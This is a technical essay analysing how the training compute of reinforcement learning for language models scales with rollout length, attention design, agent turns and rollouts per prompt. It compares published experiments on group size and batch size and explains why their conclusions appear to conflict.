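The figures for sparse attention overstate the savings because the indexer still has to compare every token with all the earlier ones. Each comparison takes little compute, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of length. *IndexCache* (2026) reports that the indexer, summed over all layers, takes a significant share of the attention computation at long contexts. Selection alone would reduce the comparisons in the main attention by a factor of about 32 for a 128K rollout, but *GLM-5*, which uses the same design, reports that it reduces attention computation on long sequences by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.

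DeepSeek-V4 goes further by merging the stored results of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge small groups and then select the most relevant, while others merge much larger groups and use all of them. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation V3.2 does to generate one more token, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* measures this in equivalent 8-bit operations rather than a plain count of additions and multiplications. The saving over standard attention would be larger, because V3.2 already had sparse attention. The quadratic term is much smaller but remains, because both kinds of layer search or use a list that grows with the text.

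Sparse attention can also destabilize RL training. The GLM-5 team found that performance collapsed after a few training steps if token selection varied slightly between runs on the same input. They switched to a slower method that always selects the same tokens.

Outsiders can't look up which design a closed model uses. Epoch AI measured how long several closed models took to begin answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the fitted curve implies that 10,000 extra tokens add 0.07 seconds at a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, they add 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Response times depend on more than FLOP, and these tests measured prompt processing rather than generation, but the results suggest that attention scales very differently in the two model families. Even for Terra, the quadratic part of the fitted curve equals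 the linear part only at about 690,000 tokens. A crossover of 12d, about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192, could be far too low for a current frontier model.

### Agent tasks

In agent tasks, such as fixing a bug in a code repository, the model writes a command, reads the result and continues. *VerlTool* (2025) describes such a rollout as alternating actions, which the model generates, and observations, which the tools return. *PEARL* (2026) notes that both accumulate, so each turn starts from a longer context than the last.

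Observations can make up most of an agent's tokens, and *The Complexity Trap* (2025) puts their share at about 84% in a simulated trajectory of a coding agent. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured average context lengths of 68,700 to 80,100 tokens, depending on the configuration, and maximums of 146,000 to 166,000. These measurements come from agents in use rather than in training, but RL on similar tasks has to process similar contexts. At 80,000 tokens, attention would add 163% to the parameter term of the 6.4-billion-parameter model.

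An observation token takes about as much computation in the RL update as a generated one, even though the trainer leaves observations out of the objective because the model did not write them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that the trainer still feeds the whole sequence through the model, because the probability of each action depends on everything before it. The backward pass also has to go through the observations, since they influenced the actions that followed.

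If each turn of a 20-turn rollout adds 4,000 tokens, 16% of them generated, the final context has 80,000 tokens, of which the model generated 12,800. If the generator and the trainer each process every token once, the parameter term is 8N × 80,000. Counting only the generated tokens would give 16% of this.

If the generator does not keep its KV cache between turns, it has to process 4,000 tokens in the first turn, 8,000 in the second, and so on up to 80,000, for a total of 840,000. This makes the parameter term for the whole rollout, including learning, 3.4 times as large. Some training methods also make the trainer repeat earlier turns. *psRL* (2026) describes one, step-wise RL, which splits a rollout into one sample per step, each containing everything before it. If both the generator and the trainer repeat the earlier turns, the parameter term is 10.5 times as large as it would be without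 repetition.

With full repetition, even the parameter term grows almost as the square of the number of turns. Doubling the example to 40 turns would multiply the tokens processed by 3.9. The number of turns can change a lot within one run. When Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5 on coding tasks, tool calls rose from 20 to 51, and the responses in each turn also got longer.

Ratios of tokens read to tokens generated are hard to compare for the same reason. If observation tokens make up 84% of the total, there are about five of them for every generated token, counting each token once. In a study of the demand for computing power, Epoch AI instead assumes agent requests with 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. Adding up such requests counts the early turns of a conversation many times. The ratio also changes during training. *Prorsa* (2026) found that the highest ratio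 over seven steps of agent RL was 1.2 times the lowest, even in a relatively stable setting. An estimate for an agent run should use token totals from the logs, with separate figures for newly processed and cached tokens.

### Is the cost linear or quadratic?

The attention computation for one additional token grows linearly with context length, while the attention computation for a whole rollout grows with the square of its length. People often describe computation as linear or quadratic in context length, and sometimes they are referring to these two different quantities. Neither description is exact for the total computation of a run.

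Compute grows approximately linearly with rollout length when rollouts are short relative to the model's width. In the 6.4-billion-parameter model, attention adds less than 10% to compute for rollouts of up to about 4,900 tokens. In a model twice as wide, the limit is about 9,800 tokens. Linear or sparse attention can extend this limit much further.

Computation approaches quadratic growth only at much longer context lengths than people tend to assume. In the same 6.4-billion-parameter model with standard attention, doubling the length multiplies computation by 2.3 at 8K tokens, 2.8 at 32K and 3.5 at 128K. Quadratic growth would give a factor of 4, and the model does not reach 3.8 until rollouts have about 440,000 tokens. Increasing the length from 8K to 32K multiplies computation by 5.7, compared with 4 under linear growth and 16 under quadratic growth. The quadratic rule fits better for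 agents that reprocess their whole history at every turn, where computation grows with the square of the number of turns.

Both rules concern the actual length of rollouts, but people often apply them to the cap. In the earlier example, in which 5% of rollouts hit a cap of 16,384 tokens, doubling the cap would at first increase computation by at most about 18%, even with standard attention. Later increases would depend on how much longer the rollouts become during training.

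## How computation grows with the number of rollouts

Tokens in one rollout do not attend to tokens in another, so rollouts of the same length each add the same amount of computation. If the number of prompts per step, the number of steps and the mean rollout length stay fixed, computation is proportional to the group size, G, whether or not the attention term is included.

In practice, developers who raise G often change something else too, and the effect on computation depends on what they hold fixed.

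### Three meanings of "more rollouts"

The table shows the effect of doubling G in the earlier worked example. As before, k = 8 and the figures exclude attention, which would add a sixth to every row.

| What stays fixed | Prompts per step | G | Steps | Rollouts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 128 | 16 | 1,000 | 2.05 million | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Prompts and steps | 128 | 32 | 1,000 | 4.10 million | 1.68 × 10²¹ |
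| Total batch and steps | 64 | 32 | 1,000 | 2.05 million | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Target score, if steps fall by half | 128 | 32 | 500 | 2.05 million | 8.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Target score, if steps fall by a quarter | 128 | 32 | 750 | 3.07 million | 1.26 × 10²¹ |

With the total batch (B × G) fixed, a larger group means fewer prompts, each sampled more times. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) sampled either 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts or 64 for each of 128. Both settings give 8,192 rollouts per round, so they take the same computation if the rollouts are equally long, but the run with larger groups needs four times as many rounds to get through its dataset. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) varied G from 8 to 32 at a fixed total batch and found that the learning curves hardly changed.

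Doubling G lowers the total computation needed to reach a fixed score only if it cuts the number of steps by more than half. The clearest measurements are in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, until it scored about 77% on recent AIME papers. With 128 prompts per update, this took 120 updates. With 1,024 prompts it took 15, so both runs used 122,880 rollouts. With 2,048 prompts it took 12 updates and 60% more rollouts.

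These runs varied the number of prompts, not G. But groups of 8 and 16 gave similar learning curves when B × G was the same, so a moderate increase in G would probably have had a similar effect. The result also depended on raising the learning rate with the batch size. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change. When the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts at the same learning rate, the run needed 67% more rollouts to reach the target.

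### The chance of a useless group

Li and colleagues counted only the rollouts that the trainer used. The number generated can be much higher, because groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are useless for training. The share of such groups is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the number of rollouts per group.

If a share s of groups is useless, the system has to generate 1 / (1 − s) groups, on average, to get one it can learn from. When all groups have the same mean length, this is also the number of generated tokens per useful token. Each cell below shows s, followed by 1 / (1 − s).

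| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8%; 1.01 | 0.003%; 1.00 | about 0; 1.00 | about 0; 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 43%; 1.76 | 19%; 1.23 | 0.1%; 1.00 | about 0; 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 92%; 12.9 | 85%; 6.73 | 53%; 2.11 | 0.6%; 1.01 |

The formula is symmetric, so the rows for 0.1 and 0.01 also apply to problems that the model solves 90% and 99% of the time. Group size matters a great deal for very hard or very easy problems, but hardly at all for those of medium difficulty.

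Learning from hard problems with large groups can take a lot of compute even when the ratio is low. At p = 0.01, the system must generate an average of about 104 rollouts to get one mixed group of eight, and about 515 to get one mixed group of 512. Only one rollout in a hundred is correct, whatever the group size. The larger group wastes less because the trainer also trains on hundreds more wrong answers.

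Real datasets mix problems of different difficulty. On the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick report that 32% of groups are useless at G = 16 and 23% at G = 32, which gives ratios of 1.47 and 1.30. The ratio cannot fall below about 1.13 on this dataset because 11% of the problems never give a signal.

The share also changes during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts and groups of eight, it rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the problems. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers also kept increasing in a real run. An estimate based on success rates before training may therefore be too low for the later stages.

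### Generated rollouts and trained rollouts

If the model generates r tokens for every token the trainer uses, the computation per trained token is (2r + 6)N. With no waste, r is 1 and this is the usual 8N. The effect of r on the total depends on how the system handles useless groups.

When p = 0.1 and G = 8, 43% of groups are useless. A system that trains on every group spends 8N per generated token, of which 6N is for training, even when the token belongs to a useless group. Khatri and colleagues drop the useless groups and update on the rest. If the trainer skips the dropped groups, computation per step falls by about a third, to 5.4N per generated token, and the batch gets smaller. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces the useless groups with groups from new prompts, so computation per step rises by 19%, to 9.5N per trained token.

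With dynamic sampling, computation is also no longer proportional to G. At p = 0.01, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 raises the number of rollouts generated per mixed group by only 4%, from 104 to 108. The computation for learning still doubles, so the total rises by 22% rather than 100%.

Both runs in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) generated more samples than their nominal batch sizes. The baseline used 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, a nominal batch of 8,192 per step. Dividing its published total number of samples by the number of steps gives about 19,500, or 2.4 times as many. The other run used 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, a nominal batch of 65,536, and generated about 105,000 samples per step, or 1.6 times as many. These ratios agree with the reported shares of samples that survived filtering, 41% and 62%. Multiplying B, G and the number of steps would therefore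 underestimate generation in both runs, and by a larger factor in the run with small groups.

Some systems set the amount of oversampling in advance. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch and generates 16 rollouts for each. It checks the rewards before training, so the discarded groups use compute only for generation. The run still takes at least 30N per trained token, nearly four times the usual 8N. If a typical prompt had a success rate of 0.1, drawing 1.23 candidates per place would have been enough on average.

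*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a different form of dynamic sampling, in which the model keeps answering the same prompt until it has at least one success and one failure. The expected number of rollouts per prompt is 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. The paper also points out that the "steps" in reports on dynamic sampling are usually learning steps, and that a run can have, for example, five times as many sampling steps. Such a run takes 16N FLOPs per trained token, twice as many as a run with equal numbers of sampling and learning steps.

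Other methods try to avoid generating useless groups. *Prompt replay* (2026) fills up to three-quarters of each batch with earlier prompts on which the model succeeded between 25% and 75% of the time. With 16 rollouts per prompt, at most 1% of the groups from these prompts would be useless if the success rates were exact and did not change. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once the model has produced a correct answer. G is then only a maximum, so estimating the computation requires the actual number of rollouts from the logs. Developers can also remove unsuitable prompts before training, as Li and colleagues did, but testing the prompts takes rollouts too, and these may not appear in the reported total.

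A trainer can also discard part of a mixed group. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) generates n rollouts per prompt and trains on the subset of m with the highest reward variance. When each answer is simply right or wrong, this means choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as far as the group allows. With n = 64 and m = 16, generation takes 128N per token of mean length and learning takes 96N, or 224N in total. This is less than the 512N needed to generate and train on all 64, but more than the 128N needed to generate and train on only 16.

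In one test, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, the ordinary run generated 16 rollouts and trained on all of them. Subset selection reached that run's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster, even though it used about twice as much computation per step. This estimate accounts for the test's use of LoRA, which makes the computation for learning closer to 4N than 6N. The researchers recommend generating two to four times as many rollouts as the trainer uses.

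### What does not grow with the group

If the generation software processes a prompt of P tokens once for the whole group, the parameter term for generation falls from 2N × G(P + L) to 2N × (P + GL). The saving is negligible for short prompts.

Sharing the prompt computation across responses matters more when prompts are long. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training on prompts of up to 20,480 tokens, some of which contain parts of four earlier attempts at the problem. For a 20,000-token prompt and 16 responses of 20,000 tokens each, sharing would cut the computation for generation by 47% but the total by only 12%, because a standard trainer still processes the prompt again with every response. Sharing also does not remove the computation each response needs to attend to the whole prompt.

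Elapsed time grows more slowly than computation because rollouts on the same GPU share memory reads. The GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, and one read serves every rollout in progress. With few rollouts, the GPU spends most of its time reading, so running more in parallel adds little delay. Xu and colleagues found that generation time per token fell by a factor of 21 when they went from 8 to 512 rollouts per GPU. By that measure, 64 times as many rollouts took only about three times as long. The gain levelled off beyond 512 rollouts.

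Learning offers much less room for this, because the trainer already processes many tokens at once. In the same test, updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU, so larger batches had to be split. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts, collecting the rollouts took 1.53 times as long and the update took 2.06 times as long.

The two *BroRL* settings show the combined effect on the same hardware. The run with groups of 512 generated 5.4 times as many rollouts per step as the baseline and trained on eight times as many. Each step took 3.6 times as long, about 55 minutes instead of 15. Step time grew less than the number of rollouts partly because more rollouts shared each prompt.

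### Group sizes in published runs

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, June 2025) put the number of rollouts per question at anywhere from a few to hundreds. The range has since widened. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of reasoning in Japanese with limited computing resources, used groups of 4 and then 8. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 2,048 to find the best way to divide a fixed budget. It measures that budget in rollouts because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will write. Converting the budget into FLOP therefore requires the mean rollout length from the logs.

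The most common number of rollouts among the runs below is 16. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) used 16 for programming tasks, while *Guided-RLVR* (2026) used 10 for maths and code. A dash means the number of prompts is missing or ambiguous.

| Run | Year | Prompts per batch | Group size | Nominal rollouts per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
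| *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* | 2026 | – | 4, then 8 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2025 | 64 | 8 | 512 |
| Li and colleagues, main runs | 2026 | 64 to 4,096 | 8 | 512 to 32,768 |
| *Guided-RLVR* | 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| *Prompt replay* | 2026 | 32 | 16 | 512 |
| Khatri and colleagues, standard setting | 2025 | 48 | 16 | 768 |
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* | 2026 | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
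| *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* | 2026 | – | 16 | – |
| *ReToolSQL* | 2026 | – | 16 | – |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | 512 | 16 | 8,192 |
| *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* | 2026 | 512 or 128 | 16 or 64 | 8,192 |
| *BroRL* | 2025 | 128 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2026 | 32 to 1,024 | 8 to 2,048 | up to 65,536 |

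Group size alone is a poor predictor of how much computation a step takes. The runs with groups of 16 use between 512 and 8,192 rollouts per batch, and systems that replace useless groups generate more rollouts than the batch contains.

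## What longer contexts and more rollouts buy

Longer rollouts and larger groups both increase the compute needed for a training step. They are worthwhile if the model ends up better or reaches the same score with less total compute. Several teams have tested this since October 2025 and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, mostly because they held different things fixed and measured compute differently. One found that groups of 512 work best for large budgets, another that models learn more per FLOP with groups of five, and a third that group size hardly matters.

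### Ceilings and midpoints

The largest set of experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and changed one setting at a time. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to the average pass rate, R, as a function of the compute used so far, C:

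R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^s)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. Compute here means GPU-hours.

The curve predicts long runs well. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half followed that fit closely. But the estimated ceiling depends on the type of curve as well as the data. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem.

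| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 14K tokens, 768 rollouts per update, groups of 16 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 32K tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 512 rollouts per update | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Groups of 8 | 0.585 | 2,542 | 2.44 |
| Groups of 24 | 0.590 | 3,054 | 2.22 |
| Groups of 32 | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
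| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

### Longer rollouts

Raising the cap from 14K to 32K tokens lifted the fitted ceiling by 0.035 but more than quadrupled the midpoint. Assuming a starting pass rate of 0.4, the fitted curves cross at about 28,000 GPU-hours, and a lower starting rate would put the crossing later. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of many of the comparison runs, the run with the shorter cap would still be about four points ahead. The longer cap is therefore the better choice only for a developer whose compute budget extends past the crossing.

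The longer cap raises the fitted ceiling by not much more than the noise between runs. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and the researchers use 0.02 as their margin of error. They also treat the spread of 0.025 between group sizes as no real difference. However, the 32K run also overtook the run with the shorter cap on separate benchmark problems, which strengthens the case for the longer cap.

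Extra computation per rollout explains only part of the delay. For the similarly sized 6.4-billion-parameter model in the example above, going from 14K to 32K tokens would roughly triple the computation even if every rollout reached the cap, but the midpoint grew by a factor of 4.4. The rest must come from poorer use of the hardware, less learning per step, or both. A curve plotted against GPU-hours cannot separate these two causes.

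Larger batches and larger models can also raise the ceiling. A batch of 2,048 rollouts at the old length cap gave the same ceiling as the 32K run and almost the same midpoint. Switching to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, raised the ceiling by 0.10. Scout also passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, excluding the compute needed to pretrain a larger model.

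A context cap that is too low for the task can seriously hurt an agent's performance. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares context budgets of 64K and 128K for a search agent with 9 billion parameters, with all other settings the same. The agent gave a valid answer 99.9% of the time at 128K and 67.0% of the time at 64K. At 64K, so many rollouts hit the limit that the agent learned to write less and use its tools less often. This reduced the tokens per rollout, so a cost estimate that assumed full-length searches would have been too high.

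The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for robots, found something similar at a smaller scale. Its developers trained the same model with caps of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens and compared the results after 40 steps. The 4K cap clearly hurt complex reasoning, while the 16K cap gave better results. Outputs under the 16K cap were only moderately longer, partly because the reward penalised length, and outputs became shorter during training under all three caps. Quadrupling the cap therefore took much less than four times the compute.

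Longer outputs eventually stop improving scores. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) plots scores against average output length for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and finds that the longest outputs score worse than shorter ones. Truncation does not explain the decline, because the pattern stayed the same when the researchers raised the test limit from 32K to 64K tokens. Most answers that had run past 32K also ran past 64K.

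High truncation rates are a warning sign in training too. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, runs with 768 rollouts per update typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of rollouts were cut off. Their final recipe avoided this by interrupting the model after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning and telling it to answer. Truncation stayed below 5% for most of the 14K run. In the run with the longer cap, it briefly reached about 4%, then fell below 2%.

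### Dividing a fixed batch

With the total batch fixed, the ceilings in the table show no trend as group size increases from 8 to 32. This fits the earlier finding that Khatri and colleagues and Li and colleagues both saw similar learning curves.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that groups of one rollout did worse than groups of eight. They divided 256 rollouts per update in nine ways, from 256 prompts with one rollout each to one prompt with 256. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. In all six combinations of model and problem set, 32 prompts with eight rollouts each scored best or close to it. This split raised the test score by 0.01 to 0.16 over 256 prompts with one rollout each.

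Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range and found an effect. On easy problems, with a fixed batch of 8,192 rollouts, covering more prompts worked better when there were few updates, and sampling each prompt more often worked better when there were many. On hard problems, the best group size rose and fell without a steady pattern. These results need not conflict with the flat ones, because Khatri and colleagues used batches about a tenth as large and groups of at most 32. They say that differences might appear in batches of more than 2,000.

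### More rollouts for each prompt

Cheng and colleagues' main experiment kept the number of prompts fixed, so the batch grew with the group size, which is the number of rollouts per prompt. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, mostly to train a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8,192 tokens. The model's initial success rate was between 30% and 60% on the easy problems and at most one in 16 on the hard ones. For each group size, they plotted the score against the total number of rollouts, and then looked for the group size with the best score at each budget.

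The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 prompts per update, scores rose quickly and then stalled for small groups, while for larger groups they rose slowly at first but kept improving. On easy problems the best size levelled off at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On hard problems it levelled off at a smaller size, and groups of 512 gave a lower final score than smaller ones. Measuring the budget in tokens instead of rollouts gave almost the same trend, but the best size rose less steeply because the highest-scoring models also wrote longer answers.

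On easy problems, larger groups mainly increased the share of problems that the model solved in all four attempts, so it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. On hard problems, they mainly increased the share that it solved at least once in four attempts. The best group size for hard problems therefore depends on the developer's goal. Larger groups help the model solve new problems, but smaller groups with more updates do more to make it reliable on problems it has already solved.

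The researchers also argue that large groups reduce interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. With the same budget, groups of 128 left fewer problems completely unsolved than groups of eight, and progress on the easy set was more even.

The amount of training data limits how large a group is useful. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to groups of 512. With 500 problems, the best size levelled off at 256, and at 512 the model overfit, improving on its training problems but getting worse on new ones.

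Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared groups of five and 64 rollouts per question on a 1-billion-parameter model. They trained it on either 10,000 easy questions, which it had solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts, or 10,000 hard ones, which it had solved in at most eight. They kept all other settings the same and trained until the score stopped improving. The model learned more per question with groups of 64 but more per FLOP with groups of five, and it reached similar final scores with both. The per-FLOP advantage of groups of five was largest when the model was trained on the hard questions and scored on whether at least one of eight answers was correct.

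The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the large groups, because both runs used the same learning rate even though a batch with 64 rollouts per prompt is 12.8 times as large as one with five. Both Li and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which would raise it by a factor of about 3.6 here. The FLOP figures are useful only for comparing the two runs, because the paper puts late training near 10⁶ FLOP, while a model of this size needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP to generate a single token.

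Xie and colleagues found modest gains from using more rollouts per prompt. Going from one to 64 raised the test score by 0.04 to 0.17, and in several cases most of the improvement came at the lower rollout counts. Going from eight to 64 takes about eight times as much computation per update but changed the scores by only −0.01 to +0.09.

The "one rollout" run also used more compute than its name suggests, because the researchers generated eight rollouts per prompt to calculate the advantage and then trained on one of them. Going from this setting to 64 multiplied the number of rollouts trained on by 64 but the number generated by only eight.

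Xie and colleagues then avoided most of this generation by keeping recent rollouts for each problem and using their rewards to calculate the advantage of new rollouts. One new rollout and seven stored ones worked about as well as eight new ones in all six combinations. This suggests that in small models, much of the benefit of a group comes from a good baseline for comparison, which old rollouts can provide with little compute. The models were small and responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning.

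### Starting from a plateau

The strongest claim for very large groups comes from *BroRL*, in which Liu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Its maths score started to rise again with groups of 512 rollouts, but stayed flat and then fell with groups of 16.

Their explanation is that drawing more samples reduces the accidental damage an update can do to correct answers the model didn't sample. An update raises the probability of sampled correct tokens and lowers that of sampled incorrect ones, and both changes help. But probabilities must add up to one, so the update also shifts the probability of every unsampled token, including some correct ones. A token with probability p is missing from all N samples with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, that is 85% with 16 samples and 0.6% with 512.

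In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, taking more samples per step prevented such losses. However, every run had 1,000 steps, so the run with 51,200 samples per step used 12,800 times as many samples as the one with four. The simulation supports the mechanism but does not show that large groups are the best use of a fixed budget.

The experiment on the real model also changed both the group size and the nominal batch, which grew eightfold, so some of the improvement could come from the larger batch. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger batch raised the ceiling even though the group size stayed at 16.

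The paper also describes the large groups as more compute-efficient, though the gain is mainly in training time. Discarding fewer samples lowers the computation per trained token by 15%, from about 10.9N to 9.2N, while the number of rollouts trained on per hour more than doubled. Most of that increase came from better use of the hardware, which the FLOP count does not reflect.

### Learning per rollout and rollouts per hour

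Li and colleagues express training speed as the learning gained from each rollout multiplied by the number of rollouts processed per hour. A larger batch saves time only if it increases the rollouts processed per hour by a larger factor than it reduces the learning from each one.

Their rollout counts exclude discarded rollouts, and their sampling favoured problems with success rates near 50%. Both choices leave little to gain from one of the main benefits of large groups, which is that the rollouts in a group are less likely to all succeed or all fail.

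The table shows how much each run needed to score about 77% on recent AIME exams, relative to the run with 128 prompts per update. All runs used groups of eight rollouts and the same hardware.

| Prompts per update | Updates | Rollouts kept | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 512 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
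| 2,048 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.42 |

Increasing the batch size up to 1,024 prompts shortened training but did not reduce the number of rollouts needed. The reference run took 11.9 hours and the fastest took 8.4. Above 1,024 prompts, each rollout improved the model less, and the gain in speed was no longer enough to compensate.

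The researchers tested the models only at intervals, so the ratios are approximate. When first recorded as reaching the target, the run with 2,048 prompts was already at 79.6%, while the run with 256 prompts was at 76.7%. The 60% penalty for very large batches is therefore probably too high, although the learning curves of the large-batch runs do fall behind the others.

### Why the results seem to conflict

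| Study | Model parameters | What changed | What stayed fixed | Cost measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | Groups of 8 to 32 | Total batch | GPU-hours |
| Liu and colleagues, *BroRL* | 1.5 billion | Groups of 16 or 512 | Starting model, hardware | Steps, hours |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 billion | 1 to 64 rollouts | Prompts per update | Training rounds |
| Cheng and colleagues | 7 billion | Groups of 8 to 2,048 | Prompts per update | Rollouts generated |
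| Bansal and colleagues | 1 billion | Groups of 5 or 64 | Prompts per update | Questions, FLOP |
| Li and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 64 to 4,096 prompts | Group size, hardware | Rollouts kept, hours |

The same data can support opposite conclusions depending on the unit of comparison. Bansal and colleagues' large groups do better than small ones per question but worse per FLOP. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using 1,024 prompts per update is eight times better than using 128 when measured in updates, 29% better in hours, and no better in rollouts.

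The *DAPO* paper reports that replacing unanimous groups lets training reach a given score sooner. However, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports that DAPO needed to generate more rollouts than ordinary GRPO in all four settings with groups of 64 or 128.

The effect of group size depends just as much on what is held fixed. When Cheng and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 512 with 32 prompts per update, the batch grew from 256 rollouts to 16,384. Their larger groups started slowly and ended higher, as did the larger batches that Khatri and colleagues tested. When the total batch stays the same, most of the effect of group size disappears, at least between 8 and 32.

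The value of each additional rollout depends on the problem's difficulty. On very hard problems, the rollouts in a larger group are less likely to all get the same result, but a larger group also uses more computation on problems the model still cannot solve. This is probably why Cheng and colleagues found that smaller groups gave a better average score on their hard set.

Results also depend on how far the model is from its performance ceiling. Early in training, small batches give more updates for the same computation, and almost any update helps. Near the ceiling, progress is slow and noisy updates can undo it, so averaging over more rollouts becomes more useful. Liu and colleagues started with a model that had already plateaued, a condition that should favor large rollout groups the most.

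For solving hard problems at least once in several attempts, Cheng and colleagues favour larger groups, whereas Bansal and colleagues found smaller ones more efficient. Bansal and colleagues used a smaller model, an easier source of problems and an unchanged learning rate, any of which might explain the disagreement, but neither team tested this.

### What an outsider can infer about an undisclosed run

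The length of a model's outputs gives some evidence of its training cap. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) notes that developers usually do not publish the cap, and estimates it from the length at which a model normally finishes reasoning. The advertised context window is a poor substitute. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 accepts 262,144 tokens, but it almost never reasons for more than 16,000, probably because its post-training did not go beyond that length. An estimate based on the full window would then be at least 16 times too high.

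Output lengths also describe only the finished model, so they overstate the mean rollout length during training if rollouts grew, and understate it if a length penalty shortened them. For agents, they leave out the text that tools returned.

Group size is much harder to infer, because groups of 8 and 32 can produce models with nearly the same score. When the number of prompts and updates is known, a plausible range of group sizes from 8 to 64 leaves the compute uncertain by a factor of eight. Knowing the total number of rollouts removes most of this uncertainty.

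A published group size can also differ from the number of rollouts generated per prompt if the system adjusts it. The method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* samples a few pilot rollouts for each prompt and generates the rest only if the prompt looks useful. With nominal groups of 64 or 128, it reached GRPO's best score with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts. With groups of 16, it needed 1.3 to 1.4 times fewer for two model sizes and almost as many as GRPO for two others.

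Runs with larger budgets probably use larger batches and longer caps, since both slowed early progress and then raised the ceiling. However, the best settings differed between models and datasets even within Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and a developer may instead choose settings that keep its hardware busy. Groups of 512 were best for a 7-billion-parameter model, but that doesn't mean a frontier run used them.

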